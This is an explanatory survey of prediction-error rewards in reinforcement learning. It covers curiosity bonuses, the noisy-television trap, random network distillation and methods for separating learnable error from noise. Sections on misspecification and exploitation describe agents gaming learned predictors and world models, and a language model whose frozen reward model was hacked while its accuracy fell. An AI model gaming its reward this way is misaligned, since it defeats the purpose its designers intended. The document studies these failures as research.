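# Learned predictors as reward: what agents do when they are trained on prediction error

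## How a prediction error becomes a reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. The reward is a number that the agent receives after each action. It usually comes from the task, such as points scored in a game or points for each parcel that a robot sorts correctly. It can also come from a learned predictor, which is a model trained on data to forecast what the agent will observe next. Designers have rewarded agents for encountering events that the predictor failed to forecast, and also for avoiding such events. They have also rewarded agents for acting as other agents expect, and for causing events to which the predictor assigns a high probability.

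Prediction error is appealing as a reward largely because task rewards often take expert knowledge to write and, in some environments, arrive so rarely that an agent acting at random almost never gets one. *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2022) gives the example of the video game Montezuma's Revenge, which gives a reward only when the player finds an object or gets out of a room. A prediction error is available at every step, without anyone having to define a task. Rewards like this are called intrinsic because the agent computes them from its own predictions or experience. But designers seldom care about prediction error itself. They hope it will stand in for what they want, such as exploration, caution or good work.

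### States, policies and forward models

The standard vocabulary, which Yuan (2022), in *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, sets out in full, is short. At each step the agent is in a state s, such as the position of a robot and its surroundings. It takes an action a. The environment then moves to a next state s′, with probabilities that depend on s and a, and a reward r arrives. The policy is the rule by which the agent chooses actions, and training adjusts the policy to raise the return, which is the sum of rewards with later ones counted for less:

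return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. When γ is 0, only the next reward counts, and when it is close to 1, rewards far in the future count almost in full. A policy's value is its average return. Training strengthens whatever behaviour raises the return, whether or not that behaviour serves the purpose behind the reward.

A forward model is a learned predictor of the next state, given the current state and an action. It may output a single best guess or a probability for every possible next state. A forward model serves as a world model when a policy uses it as a simulator, training or planning in it instead of in the real environment.

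An agent with a prediction-based reward contains two learners. *Intrinsic Motivations and Open-ended Learning* (Baldassarre, 2019) describes the arrangement as a component that acquires knowledge (here, the predictor), a mechanism that measures that knowledge, and a component that learns from the measurement (the policy). Training pushes the predictor to reduce its error, but what it pushes the policy to do depends on how the mechanism turns that error into a reward.

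### The family of rewards

Write e for the size of the error on one transition, for instance the distance between the predicted next state and the observed one. The simplest reward is e itself, and an agent trained on it is an error-seeker. Reversing the sign gives −e, which produces an error-avoider. A less obvious choice is the fall in error, which Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, write as the error on a transition before the predictor updates on it, minus the error on the same transition afterwards:

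r = e(before the update) − e(after the update)

This rewards learning progress, and its agent is a progress-seeker.

The remaining reward in this family requires a predictor that outputs probabilities. The reward is log q(s′), where q(s′) is the probability the predictor assigned to what happened next. Surprise is −log q(s′). Logarithms are natural throughout, so surprise is 0 for an event with a predicted probability of 1, 0.69 for a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 for 0.01.

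Aubret and colleagues start from surprise, the negative logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to the outcome. They assume that the predictor's output is a bell curve of fixed width, centred on its best guess. The negative logarithm of that curve is, up to constants, the squared distance from the centre. So rewarding squared error amounts to rewarding surprise for a predictor that cannot express that some outcomes are harder to predict than others.

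If the predictor learns only from the agent's own experience, the log-probability reward is more or less −e again. But the predictor can instead learn from other data, such as recordings of a skilled person, and then "probable" means "probable in those recordings". The formula is the same, but it can reward quite different behaviour.

### What learning can remove

How large is the error on average, and how far can training bring it down? For squared error the answer takes a few lines. Let y be the outcome, with true mean μ and variance σ², and let m be the prediction, fixed before the outcome arrives. Split the miss into two pieces:

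m − y = (m − μ) + (μ − y)

Squaring gives (m − μ)² + 2(m − μ)(μ − y) + (μ − y)². Now average over outcomes. The quantity μ − y averages to zero, so the middle term vanishes, and what is left is

expected squared error = (m − μ)² + σ²

The first term is the predictor's squared bias, its distance from the best possible guess. The second is the noise in the outcome.

Surprise splits in the same manner. Suppose outcomes occur with true probabilities p(y) and the predictor assigns q(y). Add and subtract log p(y) inside the average:

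expected surprise = −Σ p(y) log q(y) = −Σ p(y) log p(y) + Σ p(y) log [p(y)/q(y)]

The first sum on the right is the entropy of the true outcome, which measures how unpredictable it is to someone who knows all the probabilities. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the predictor from the truth, which is never negative and equals zero only when q matches p. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) derives both identities from the general statement that the expected loss of a prediction is the expected loss of predicting with the true distribution plus the extra loss from using a different one.

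A coin makes this concrete. Code heads as 1 and tails as 0, take a fair coin, and let the predictor put 0.7 on heads. Its expected squared error is 0.29, made up of 0.04 of bias (0.2 squared) and 0.25 of noise. Its expected surprise is 0.78, made up of 0.09 of divergence and 0.69 of entropy. More flips will teach the predictor that the right number is 0.5, and the 0.04 and the 0.09 will disappear. The 0.25 and the 0.69 will not. (Some papers score the probabilities of heads and tails separately and add the two, as Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) do in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*. A fair coin then scores 0.5 and not 0.25, with no change in substance.)

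Prediction error can come from epistemic uncertainty, which is ignorance that more data would remove, or from aleatoric uncertainty, which is noise that no amount of learning removes. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for an ideal Bayesian predictor, the expected surprise of an observation equals the information it carries about how the environment works plus the entropy of the noise. A designer who wants an agent to gather information would like to reward only the first quantity, but a reward based on surprise includes both.

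This split is less clear in practice. Bickford Smith and colleagues object, with some justification, that researchers use "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for several quantities that need not coincide. A real predictor also has limited capacity, so its error levels off at the true noise plus whatever that predictor will never learn, as Bhaskara and Wang point out. The amount left to learn also depends on how error is measured. In an example from Paplhám and colleagues, a predictor gives 0.55 to an event whose true probability is 0.9. Its divergence from the truth is 0.29, so further learning can still reduce a surprise-based error considerably. It can't reduce the rate of wrong guesses, because the predictor already favors the more likely outcome.

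In ordinary machine learning the data are given, so the noise term in these identities is constant and can be ignored. An agent, however, chooses where to go, so its policy can change the noise term by changing which outcomes it encounters. If the reward contains that term, training will push the policy to do so.

### Three rooms

Consider an agent that can move freely between three rooms and has looked into each once. The first is a still room where nothing ever changes, so the predictor's error is 0. The second is a workshop full of unfamiliar but entirely regular machinery. The error there starts at 1.0 and halves every ten visits, so after n visits it is 2^(−n/10). In the third room, a screen shows fair coin flips. The predictor already outputs 0.5 and the outcome is always 0 or 1, so the squared error is 0.25 on every visit.

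| Reward for the next visit | Still room | Workshop, new | Workshop, after 20 visits | Workshop, after 50 visits | Screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | 0 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| Minus the error | 0 | −1.00 | −0.25 | −0.03 | −0.25 |
| Expected fall in error | 0 | 0.067 | 0.017 | 0.002 | 0 |

The error-seeker first goes to the workshop, where the reward is highest, and the predictor learns. After 20 visits the workshop's reward has fallen to 0.25, the same as the screen's, and one visit later it is lower. The agent then moves to the screen and stays there, which is a simple case of the noisy-television problem. Giving more weight to future rewards would not help, because the workshop can yield at most about 3.7 more in total, however many times the agent visits, and the screen yields that much in 15 visits.

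The error-avoider never leaves the still room. Its reward is minus the prediction error, so the most it can get is 0, and the still room gives it 0 from the start. The workshop becomes predictable in the end, but the agent would get negative rewards while learning to predict it and at most 0 afterward. Leaving would therefore lower its total reward at any discount factor.

Only the progress-seeker stays in the workshop for as long as there is something to learn. Its reward there is small and shrinking, but it would get none in the other two rooms. The error can fall from 1.0 to 0 only once, so the total reward from the workshop can never exceed 1.0. The table makes this agent's task look easier than it is, because it lists the expected fall in error. A real agent has to estimate the fall from single observations, and Baldassarre notes that the resulting signal is noisy and slow to adjust.

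Bhaskara and Wang tested agents on a grid of 30 by 30 cells. In half of the cells, the agent saw a fixed pattern of 200 black or white pixels, which a predictor could learn. In the other half, each pixel was redrawn on every visit, with equal chances of black and white. The agent rewarded for raw prediction error stopped visiting the learnable half entirely within the first few thousand of 35,000 steps. At the end, its predictor's average error on the learnable cells was 7.11, about the same as guessing 0.5 for every pixel. An agent that moved at random finished with an error of 2.35.

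### When the reward is wrong and when the predictor is wrong

The error-seeker ends up at the screen even though the predictor has made no mistake there, since 0.5 is the best possible output for a fair coin. With a perfect predictor of all three rooms, the result is worse, because the workshop gives no reward from the outset and the agent goes straight to the screen. This is misspecification: the reward favours unwanted behaviour even if the predictor is perfect. A better predictor cannot fix this, so the designers have to change the reward formula.

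Exploitation is a different failure, in which the policy gets reward from the predictor's errors rather than from the behaviour the designers intended. Suppose the designers want the agent to do joinery. They train a predictor on recordings of a joiner at work and reward the agent at each moment with log q, where q is the probability the predictor gave to what happened next. In the recordings, a joiner who has picked up a saw is still holding it motionless a second later only one time in a hundred, but the predictor gives this a probability of 0.9. An agent that picks up the saw and freezes therefore receives −0.1 per second, where an accurate predictor would have given it −4.6. The whole gain comes from the predictor's error, which more training data about saws would correct.

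The same set-up also contains a misspecification, which needs a different fix from the previous problem. What happens next is almost certain while a joiner waits for glue to dry, but less so while the joiner saws. By the second identity, even a perfect predictor of the joiner therefore rewards watching glue more than cutting wood, and further recordings will not change that.

Exploitation is slightly different when the predictor is a world model and the reward comes from the task. *RENEW* (2026) describes a policy that finds transitions the learned model misestimates, and so collects high returns that do not carry over to the true environment. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines exploitability by comparing two policies. Suppose careful cutting and gluing produces a finished chair in 80% of real attempts and hitting the bench produces none, but the world model predicts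 60% for careful work and 90% for hitting the bench. The model has reversed the order of the two policies, and the paper calls the model and the true environment exploitable whenever this happens for some pair of policies. Reward hacking has the same definition, with two reward functions in place of two models of the environment.

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) uses a different classification, which separates flaws in the reward signal from bugs and gaps in the learning environment. It describes the boundary as fuzzy because rewards and environments jointly specify a task. Learned predictors make the boundary even less clear, since a mistaken forecast is a flaw in the reward when the predictor computes the reward, but a bug in the environment when the policy trains inside the predictor. A clearer way to classify a problem is to ask whether it would remain if the predictor were perfect.

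A blind spot is a part of the world that the predictor does not represent, or that never appeared in its training data, so its output there is meaningless. The first kind can be deliberate. Many systems compute the error on a compressed description of the state, and as Aubret and colleagues explain, the choice of description determines what earns reward. If the description leaves out the screen, the coin no longer attracts an agent that seeks error. If it also leaves out smoke, a fire in the workshop will not change the reward. The second kind occurs if the agent covers its camera and no recording ever showed a covered lens. The predictor still outputs a probability, but the number is an arbitrary result of its training. This does no harm until the policy finds that covering the camera earns reward and begins to exploit it.

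### Frozen and co-trained predictors

The results in the three rooms depended on the predictor being co-trained, meaning that it kept learning while the agent moved about. A frozen predictor receives no updates while the policy trains against it. With one, the workshop's error stays at 1.0, so the error-seeker never leaves for the screen, even though the predictor learns nothing from its visits. The progress-seeker earns a reward of 0 in every room, so it has no preference among them. Only the error-avoider behaves as before.

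Elmoznino and colleagues use an intermediate case, a sequence model, which is a network that reads the whole history of an episode before each prediction. Its weights are frozen, but its forecasts improve as the history grows. In the workshop, its error would fall as usual, then jump back to 1.0 when the next episode began with an empty history.

Freezing the predictor keeps the reward stable, but it also gives the policy unlimited time to find the predictor's mistakes, and nothing corrects them once the policy has found them. The same problem appears in experiments with frozen reward models, which are networks that score behaviour instead of forecasting observations. In *Cooper* (2025), a language model was trained on mathematics problems using a frozen reward model. Around step 120, the reward rose sharply to nearly 1.0, the maximum, while accuracy on test problems fell from 58% to below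 52%. When the reward model was trained alongside the policy, rewards stayed near 0.5 and accuracy finished at 58%. Freezing the reward model does not always cause such a collapse. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) reports a frozen reward model whose predicted return climbed far above anything achievable while true performance collapsed, but this happened severely in only one of the training runs, and the effect on the average was not significant.

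Co-training closes such gaps by collecting fresh data wherever the policy goes, but it also lets the policy determine what the predictor learns. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that a policy and an evaluator that adapt to each other without outside grounding can collapse into shared shortcuts. The error-avoider is a simple example. It stays in the still room, so the predictor gets data only from there, its error on the workshop remains at 1.0, and the agent never has a reason to go there.

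## Rewarding surprise, 1991 to 2018, and how noise traps the agent

The error-seeker is the oldest agent in this family, and it was originally meant to produce a better predictor. Around 1990, several research groups were building controllers around a learned model of the environment, and some of them trained the model on whatever a randomly acting agent encountered. In *A possibility for implementing curiosity and boredom in model-building neural controllers*, Schmidhuber (1991) instead used reinforcement learning to select the model's training experience. At each step, the agent's reward was the error its forward model had just made.

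The agent gets a high reward where the model predicts badly, so training makes the policy return there. Each return gives the model more data on the transitions it gets wrong. As its predictions improve, the reward falls, and the agent moves on to something the model cannot yet predict. Schmidhuber called the two halves of this loop curiosity and boredom. The loop needed no task and could use any sensible reinforcement learning algorithm.

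The same year, *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (Schmidhuber, 1991) pointed out that the reward never runs out in a random part of the environment, such as the screen of coin flips, or where a regularity is too complicated for the model to learn. *Self-Motivated Development Through Rewards for Predictor Errors / Improvements* (Schmidhuber, 2005) traced the problem to the first design's optimistic assumption that the predictor will improve wherever its error is high. Schmidhuber's remedy was to reward the improvement itself. Improvement proved hard to compute with large neural networks, and much of the deep-learning work of the 2010s went back to rewarding raw error.

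*Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention* (2007) gives an early version of the now standard illustration of the noisy-television problem, in which an agent sits in front of a screen full of white noise. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) still lists this problem as the well-known difficulty with rewarding prediction error.

### An error bonus for Atari games

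By 2015 deep neural networks could learn to play many Atari video games from the screen image alone, but they usually explored only by taking occasional random actions. In *Incentivizing Exploration In Reinforcement Learning With Deep Predictive Models*, Stadie, Levine and Abbeel (2015) added a bonus for prediction error to the game score. They wanted the agent to learn the game faster, rather than to build a good model of it as in earlier work.

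The method first compresses each screen image s into a short list of numbers, σ(s). A forward model M takes σ(s) and the action and predicts the compressed version of the next image. The error is the squared distance between the prediction and what arrived:

e = ‖σ(s′) − M(σ(s), a)‖²

The agent then trains on

reward = game reward + β · (e / e_max) / (t · C)

where e_max is the largest error so far, t is the number of steps so far, and β and C are constants that the designers choose. Dividing by e_max keeps the bonus on a fixed scale. Dividing by t makes it fade, so the same relative error earns a thousand times less at step 1,000,000 than at step 1,000. This limits how long a source of noise can distract the agent, though it also cuts the bonus for a new area that the agent reaches late.

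When Stadie and colleagues had the forward model predict raw pixels, the bonus was nearly the same at most steps, so it could not guide the agent's exploration. They therefore used an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress an image into a few numbers and rebuild it from them. They updated the forward model once every 50,000 steps, while the policy was training on the bonus it produced.

They tested the bonus on 14 games that were hard for earlier methods. On a measure of learning speed, it beat three other exploration methods in seven of them. In Bowling, the agent without a bonus settled for knocking down six pins per frame. With the bonus, the forward model soon learned to predict that result, so the bonus for it fell and the agent tried other ways of releasing the ball. Its score rose from 68 to about 130. In Seaquest, where a submarine has to surface for air, the better version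 of the method scored 4,472 against 2,106.

Two of the results were bad. In Montezuma's Revenge, every method scored zero. In Q\*bert, the bonus reduced the score from 4,649 to about 3,300. The background changes colour after the first level, and because the forward model could not adapt quickly, almost every state earned a similar bonus. Stadie and colleagues also acknowledged the older problem that their method treats every misprediction as a fault in the model, which is correct only if the environment is deterministic.

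### Keeping only what the agent can affect

An agent watching leaves move in a breeze will never predict the position of each leaf, and the leaves have no bearing on anything it does. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) used this example to argue for a different kind of compression. The features should include what the agent can control and what can affect it, such as a car that someone else is driving, but not the leaves.

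Their Intrinsic Curiosity Module gets such features from a second prediction task. An encoder φ turns each image into 288 numbers. An inverse model receives φ(s) and φ(s′), the encodings before and after a step, and has to guess which action the agent took in between. Training adjusts the encoder to make this guess more accurate. Since the leaves give no clue to the action, the encoder gains nothing by representing them. A forward model then predicts φ(s′) from φ(s) and the action, and the reward is proportional to its error:

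r = (η/2) · ‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖²

Here φ̂(s′) is the prediction and η sets the scale. The inverse task also prevents the encoder from turning every image into zeros. Such an encoding would be trivial for the forward model to predict, but the inverse model could not recover the action from it.

The main test was a three-dimensional maze of nine rooms, built on the game Doom, with a reward of 1 only for finding a vest. When the agent started 270 steps from the vest, the same learning algorithm without curiosity never found it, while the agent with the curiosity module found it every time. From 350 steps away, the agent with the module reached a perfect score in 66% of runs, and a version that predicted pixels always failed. Pathak and colleagues then returned the agent to the shorter distance and replaced 40% of the image with white noise. The agent with the module still got a perfect score, but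 the pixel version, which had succeeded from this distance without the noise, did much worse.

They also trained an agent on Super Mario Bros. with no reward from the game. It crossed more than 30% of the first level and learned to kill or dodge enemies, probably because dying early limits how much of the game it sees. It could not get past a pit that takes a precise sequence of 15 to 20 key presses to jump.

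Further training on curiosity could also make a policy worse. A policy trained on the first level covered an average distance of 319 on the third level without further training, but only 97.5 after more training there on curiosity alone. Pathak and colleagues explain that the agent could not get past one hard point and had already learned to predict everything before it, so the reward was almost zero and the policy slowly degenerated.

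### Fifty-four environments without a task reward

In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents in 54 environments: 48 Atari games, Super Mario Bros., two simulated robotics tasks, a version of Pong in which the agent played both sides, and two mazes. The agents' only reward was surprise, measured as squared prediction error.

They also withheld the signal that a game had ended. That signal can reveal the task, since an agent that gets a point for each moment it stays alive will score well in a game like Breakout. Without it, dying is an ordinary transition back to the start of the game. The start is familiar and earns little reward, so agents mostly learned to stay alive, though the news site Quartz reported that some died on purpose to see the "Game Over" screen.

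The study compared four ways of describing the image to the forward model. Raw pixels keep all the information but are hard to predict, and they did badly everywhere. A variational autoencoder, which learns a compressed description of the image, did fairly well but was unstable. The other two were the inverse-model features of Pathak and colleagues and, more surprisingly, the output of a network with random weights that was never trained. Random features can lose important information, but they do not change while the forward model is learning to predict them.

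Agents with inverse-model features outscored an agent acting at random in 75% of the Atari games, and agents with random features did so in 70%. Random play is a low bar, and in a few games, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey, a curious agent could do worse. But some of the behaviour was impressive for 2018. The Mario agent, trained on 2,048 copies of the game running in parallel, discovered 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses. Curiosity also helped in mazes that had a goal, which the next experiment required.

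An agent trained without the game's score can still collect points. Burda and colleagues suggest that this is because designers arrange their games so that progress brings new things to see. In Breakout, hitting more bricks scores points and also produces patterns the forward model has not been trained on.

Other games show how loose this connection is. The Pong agent that controlled both paddles learned to keep the ball in play for so long that the emulator broke down. OpenAI's *Reinforcement learning with prediction based rewards*, an account of this work for a general audience, adds that the agent tried to prolong the game rather than win it even against the game's built-in opponent. In Bowling, the agent did better than agents trained on a simplified form of the score. OpenAI's explanation is that the scoreboard flashes unpredictably after a strike, so the agent scored well as a side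 effect of seeking the flashes.

### The television in the maze

Burda and colleagues saw no noisy-television effect in their games, so they created it in a maze of nine rooms with a reward of 1 at the far end. The agent could move forward, turn left, turn right or do nothing. Without curiosity it never found the goal, and with curiosity it usually learned to reach the goal every time. They then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an extra action that switched the television to a random channel.

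Learning slowed drastically with both random features and inverse-model features, but some agents still reached the goal consistently after much longer training. Harri Edwards, one of the researchers, told Quartz that agents could leave the television when their surroundings seemed more interesting than the next channel. This is consistent with how the reward is calculated, because a new room can earn more than the television until the forward model has learned to predict the room.

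The inverse-model features had coped with white noise over 40% of the image, but they failed here. The inverse model identifies the action by comparing the encodings before and after it. When the agent stands in front of the television, pressing the button can change the picture, while doing nothing leaves the view the same. For the inverse model to tell these actions apart, the encoder has to give different channels different codes. The forward model must then predict the code of the next channel, which is random.

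If each press picks one of two equally likely channels, coded 0 and 1, the agent earns a reward of 0.25 per press. Doing nothing leaves the picture unchanged and earns 0, so the agent presses the button.

White noise that is there whatever the agent does gives no clue to the action, so the encoder can drop it. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) calls this state noise, and calls the channel-switching kind action-triggered noise. The filter worked as Pathak and colleagues had designed it to, since the agent does control whether the channel changes. But with many ordinary actions, such as rolling a die, the agent controls when something happens and nobody can predict what will happen.

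In *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021) reproduced the trap in grid mazes of four and six rooms. An agent rewarded for squared prediction error explored these mazes well, but it explored very little once the researchers added a television that responded to its actions.

### Predicting a random network instead of the future

Two months after the large-scale study, much of the same team published a bonus that does not involve predicting the future at all. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, start with a target network f, whose weights are random and never change. A second network, f̂, trains on the images that the agent sees and tries to reproduce the target's output for each one. The bonus for an image x is the remaining error:

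i(x) = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

A network usually makes smaller errors on inputs that resemble its training data, so the bonus is high for unfamiliar images and low for familiar ones, even though the target's output has no meaning. Because f always gives the same output for the same image, the answer has no randomness. The designers can also give f̂ the same architecture as f, so that it can in principle learn the target exactly.

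They compared this with a bonus for forward-model error, changing only the prediction problem. Both agents also received the game score, and a third agent received only the game score. The final average scores were as follows.

| Game | Random network distillation | Forward-model error | No bonus | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 8,152 | 400 | 2,497 | 4,753 |
| Private Eye | 8,666 | 33 | 105 | 69,571 |
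| Venture | 1,859 | 1,712 | 0 | 1,188 |
| Gravitar | 3,906 | 3,371 | 3,426 | 3,351 |
| Solaris | 3,282 | 3,246 | 3,387 | 12,327 |
| Pitfall! | −3 | 0 | 0 | 6,464 |

In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent did worse with the forward-model bonus than with no bonus at all. The researchers found it moving back and forth between two rooms. Their version of the game sometimes repeated the agent's previous action instead of the one it chose, a common precaution that stops agents from memorising a fixed sequence of moves. An agent at the edge of a room therefore could not know whether its next step would take it across. Because the two rooms look different, the prediction error at the boundary was large and permanent, so the repeated actions unintentionally had the same effect as a noisy television.

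Random network distillation avoids this trap because the bonus is small whichever room comes next. The agent has seen both rooms many times, and f̂ has learned the target's output for each. The best agents often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level, and occasionally one completed the level. Agents trained only on the bonus, without the game score, found more than half of the rooms.

Once the agent had collected all the points it could reliably get, it often kept taking risks, jumping back and forth over a moving skull or stepping between laser gates. Burda and colleagues suggest that such moments remain rare in the agent's experience because they are hard to reach. The bonus was also too weak to teach long-term planning. Completing the level requires saving two keys for the last two doors and giving up the immediate points for using them earlier, which the agent managed only by luck.

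These scores depended on more than the bonus, since most of the runs also used about two billion frames of play. In *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019) gave several bonuses to the same learning algorithm. In their tests, the recent bonuses did not significantly improve results on Montezuma's Revenge or the other hard games, and on easier games a bonus could do worse than occasional random actions. A good part of the progress of those years may therefore have come from better learning algorithms and more data.

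OpenAI described random network distillation as immune to the noisy-television problem. This is right for a television with a limited number of channels, since the agent eventually sees them all, but less clear for static, where every frame is new. The target network's output is still deterministic, but f̂ must predict it for images it was not trained on. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* warns that strong noise can attract agents that seek novelty as well as those that seek prediction error.

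### Which failures would a perfect predictor fix?

The channel-switching television is a clear case of a misspecified reward. As Burda and colleagues note in the large-scale study, even an agent with a perfect forward model would seek out the most random transitions. The boundary between the two rooms is another case of the same problem.

Exploitation is harder to define for an error-seeker, because its useful reward also comes from the predictor's mistakes. In a fully deterministic game, a perfect forward model would remove all reward, and the agent would have no reason to explore. The reward becomes harmful when it comes from mistakes that the agent's visits do not correct. Leaves in a breeze can have this effect even if their motion is not truly random, because the model is too limited to learn it. In Q\*bert, a milder example, the model adapted slowly to the new background, so the bonus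 spread over nearly every state and misled the agent without it having to seek anything out.

Prediction error can also come from missing information. If an opponent's next move depends on something off the screen, even the best possible predictor that sees only the screen will sometimes be wrong. More training cannot help, but the designers could fix this by showing the predictor more of the game, without changing the reward formula.

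The Pong rallies don't fit either label well. With a perfect model of a deterministic game of Pong, the agent would get no reward for a long rally or a win. It wasn't trained to win, and it kept rallies going because the ball was still hard to predict.

Random network distillation removes the misspecification at the television, because a predictor f̂ that matched the random network perfectly would give the agent no reward there. If the agent still stays to watch static, its reward comes from f̂ failing to generalise to new frames. The agent is then exploiting the predictor's errors, and a better predictor could in principle stop this.

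## Attempts to reward only what can be learned

Other researchers kept the forward model, which random network distillation drops, and tried to reward the agent only for the part of the model's prediction error that more data would remove. The agent observes only the total error, so each method below uses a second estimate alongside the forward model's prediction.

### Paying for the fall in error

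The second 1991 proposal by Schmidhuber already contained such an estimate. Next to the forward model sits a confidence network C, which receives the same input and learns to output the size of the error that the model will make. Both networks train on each new observation, and the reward is the change in C's output for that input:

r = C(before its update) − C(after its update)

As the model improves in some situation, C's output gradually falls, and the agent's reward is the size of the drop. When the agent watches a screen of coin flips, C's output settles near 0.25 and then fluctuates, so the positive and negative rewards roughly cancel.

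The method assumes that C tracks the model's real error, but a new C does not. If C starts near 0 and the model's error in the workshop is 1.0, C's output first has to rise, and while it rises the agent gets negative rewards in the only room of the three where it could learn something.

Schmidhuber tested the idea in a world of 100 states that reacted partly at random and partly by fixed rules. The model's error on the fixed reactions fell up to ten times faster than when the agent acted at random.

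Bhaskara and Wang tested a reward equal to the fall in error on the latest transition, without C. This can go wrong when the outcome is random. Suppose the predictor outputs 0.5 for a coin flip, and each update moves its output a tenth of the way towards the result. After heads, the output is 0.55, and the squared error on that flip falls from 0.25 to 0.2025. The agent gets a reward of 0.0475, as it would have for tails. But the predictor is now slightly worse, since its expected error on the next flip has risen from 0.25 to 0.2525. The screen keeps giving a reward of about 0.05 per visit indefinitely, while the workshop gives 0.067 at first and less than the screen after five visits.

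In Bhaskara and Wang's grid of learnable and random cells, the agent with this reward spent 32% of its last 5,000 steps in the learnable half. An agent that moved at random spent 43% there and ended with a better predictor. They point out that random movement is a strong baseline in an open grid and would do worse in a maze. They attribute the result to the variance of a single observation. The coin example suggests that the estimate is also biased towards noise.

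### Disagreement between several models

Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019), in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, trained five forward models instead of one. The models start from different random weights, and each trains on a different random sample of the agent's experience. The reward is the variance of their predictions:

r = average over the models of ‖fᵢ(s, a) − f̄(s, a)‖²

Here fᵢ is one model's prediction and f̄ is the mean of all five. In unfamiliar places the predictions differ because they still depend on the starting weights. Where outcomes are random, all five models should converge on the average outcome. If each model outputs the average of n separate coin flips, the variance between them is about 0.25/n, which is 0.01 after 25 flips, while every model's squared error stays near 0.25.

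The formula does not contain the next state, so the agent can compute the reward before it acts. Pathak and colleagues used this to adjust the policy directly along the reward's gradient, which takes far fewer trials than ordinary reinforcement learning. *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (2020) added a world model to the disagreement reward, so the agent could plan routes to places where it expected the models to disagree.

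One test used pictures of handwritten digits. A 0 was always followed by another 0, and a 1 by a random digit from 2 to 9. Disagreement fell almost to zero for both, while prediction error stayed higher for the random digits. In the maze with the channel-switching television, the agent rewarded for disagreement did better than the one rewarded for prediction error. Without the television, the two did about equally well.

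One experiment used a real robot arm with three objects on a table in front of it. After 700 training interactions, 67% of the disagreement policy's actions touched objects it had not encountered before, compared with 17% of random actions and 1% of actions by a policy trained on prediction error. But only the disagreement policy followed the gradient directly during training, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the reward from the effect of the training method.

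Models can agree and still be wrong. Jarrett, Tallec and colleagues (2022) object in *Curiosity in Hindsight* that large ensembles are hard to train and that their members often converge too early on the same outputs. The agent then earns no reward for visiting places that all the models still predict incorrectly, so it has no reason to collect the data that would correct them.

### Subtracting the predicted noise

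Aleatoric mapping agents need only one network, with two outputs. One is the usual prediction ŝ′ of the next image, and the other is a variance σ̂² for each pixel, meant to capture how noisy that pixel is. Mavor-Parker and colleagues subtract the predicted noise from the observed error:

r = average over pixels of [(s′ − ŝ′)² − ησ̂²]

The weight η was 1 or 2 in their experiments. In the form they used for the video games, the network trains to minimise, for each pixel,

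(s′ − ŝ′)² / (2σ̂²) + ½ log σ̂²

Raising σ̂² makes the first term smaller and the second larger. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the average loss is lowest when σ̂² equals the expected squared error. That error is noise plus squared bias, so σ̂² measures only noise once the prediction ŝ′ has become accurate. Before that, it can also include error due to ignorance. After 20 visits to the workshop, the error is 0.25, all of it due to ignorance. If σ̂² has already reached 0.25, the reward with η = 1 is 0, and the agent leaves a room in which it could still learn. The method works only if σ̂² rises slowly in such places and quickly in noisy ones, and nothing in the loss guarantees this.

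In the grid mazes, a television that responded to the agent's actions had almost no effect on the aleatoric mapping agent's exploration. In Super Mario Bros. and Space Invaders, the researchers added an action that replaced the next frame with randomly chosen photographs. The aleatoric mapping agent then beat agents using raw pixel error, inverse-model features and random network distillation, though the agents using inverse-model features and random network distillation did better than it when the distraction was absent. *How to Stay Curious while avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues, 2022), the published version of this work, stresses that noise triggered by the agent's own actions can trap methods previously thought immune to it.

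They also found a naturally occurring trap in the Atari game Bank Heist, where the player drives a getaway car through mazes and the banks move to random places whenever the car enters a new maze. An agent rewarded for prediction error on inverse-model features kept driving in and out of mazes, dropping dynamite whose explosions it could not predict. It scored well because banks sometimes reappeared on top of the car. Subtracting the noise from the prediction error made the agent cover more of the maze but lowered its game score.

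Mavor-Parker and colleagues acknowledge that the variance estimate may be unreliable far from the training data, which is where an exploring agent is supposed to go. They report that clipping negative rewards and using a policy with some randomness offset "potentially deceptive" rewards in practice.

### Explaining the outcome afterwards

Jarrett and colleagues avoid estimating the amount of noise. Their example is a bet that a hidden die will show a 6. A player who loses could not have predicted this, but can conclude that the die showed something from 1 to 5, and given that fact the loss is no surprise. Someone who didn't know the rules could not explain the result even afterwards. So the reward measures how badly the model reconstructs an outcome when it receives a summary z of whatever was unpredictable about it:

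r = (1/λ) · ‖s′ − f(s, a, z)‖² + log [p(z | s, a) / p(z)]

A generator network produces z after the event, from the state, the action and the outcome. The constant λ sets the balance between the two terms.

With the first term alone, the generator could copy the outcome into z. Reconstruction would then be perfect everywhere, and the agent would get no reward for exploring. The second term prevents this because it is positive on average when z depends on the state and action, and so contains something the model could have predicted. The model and the generator are trained to minimize the sum of the two terms, while the policy is trained to maximize it. For a coin, z needs to record only heads or tails, and both terms go to zero.

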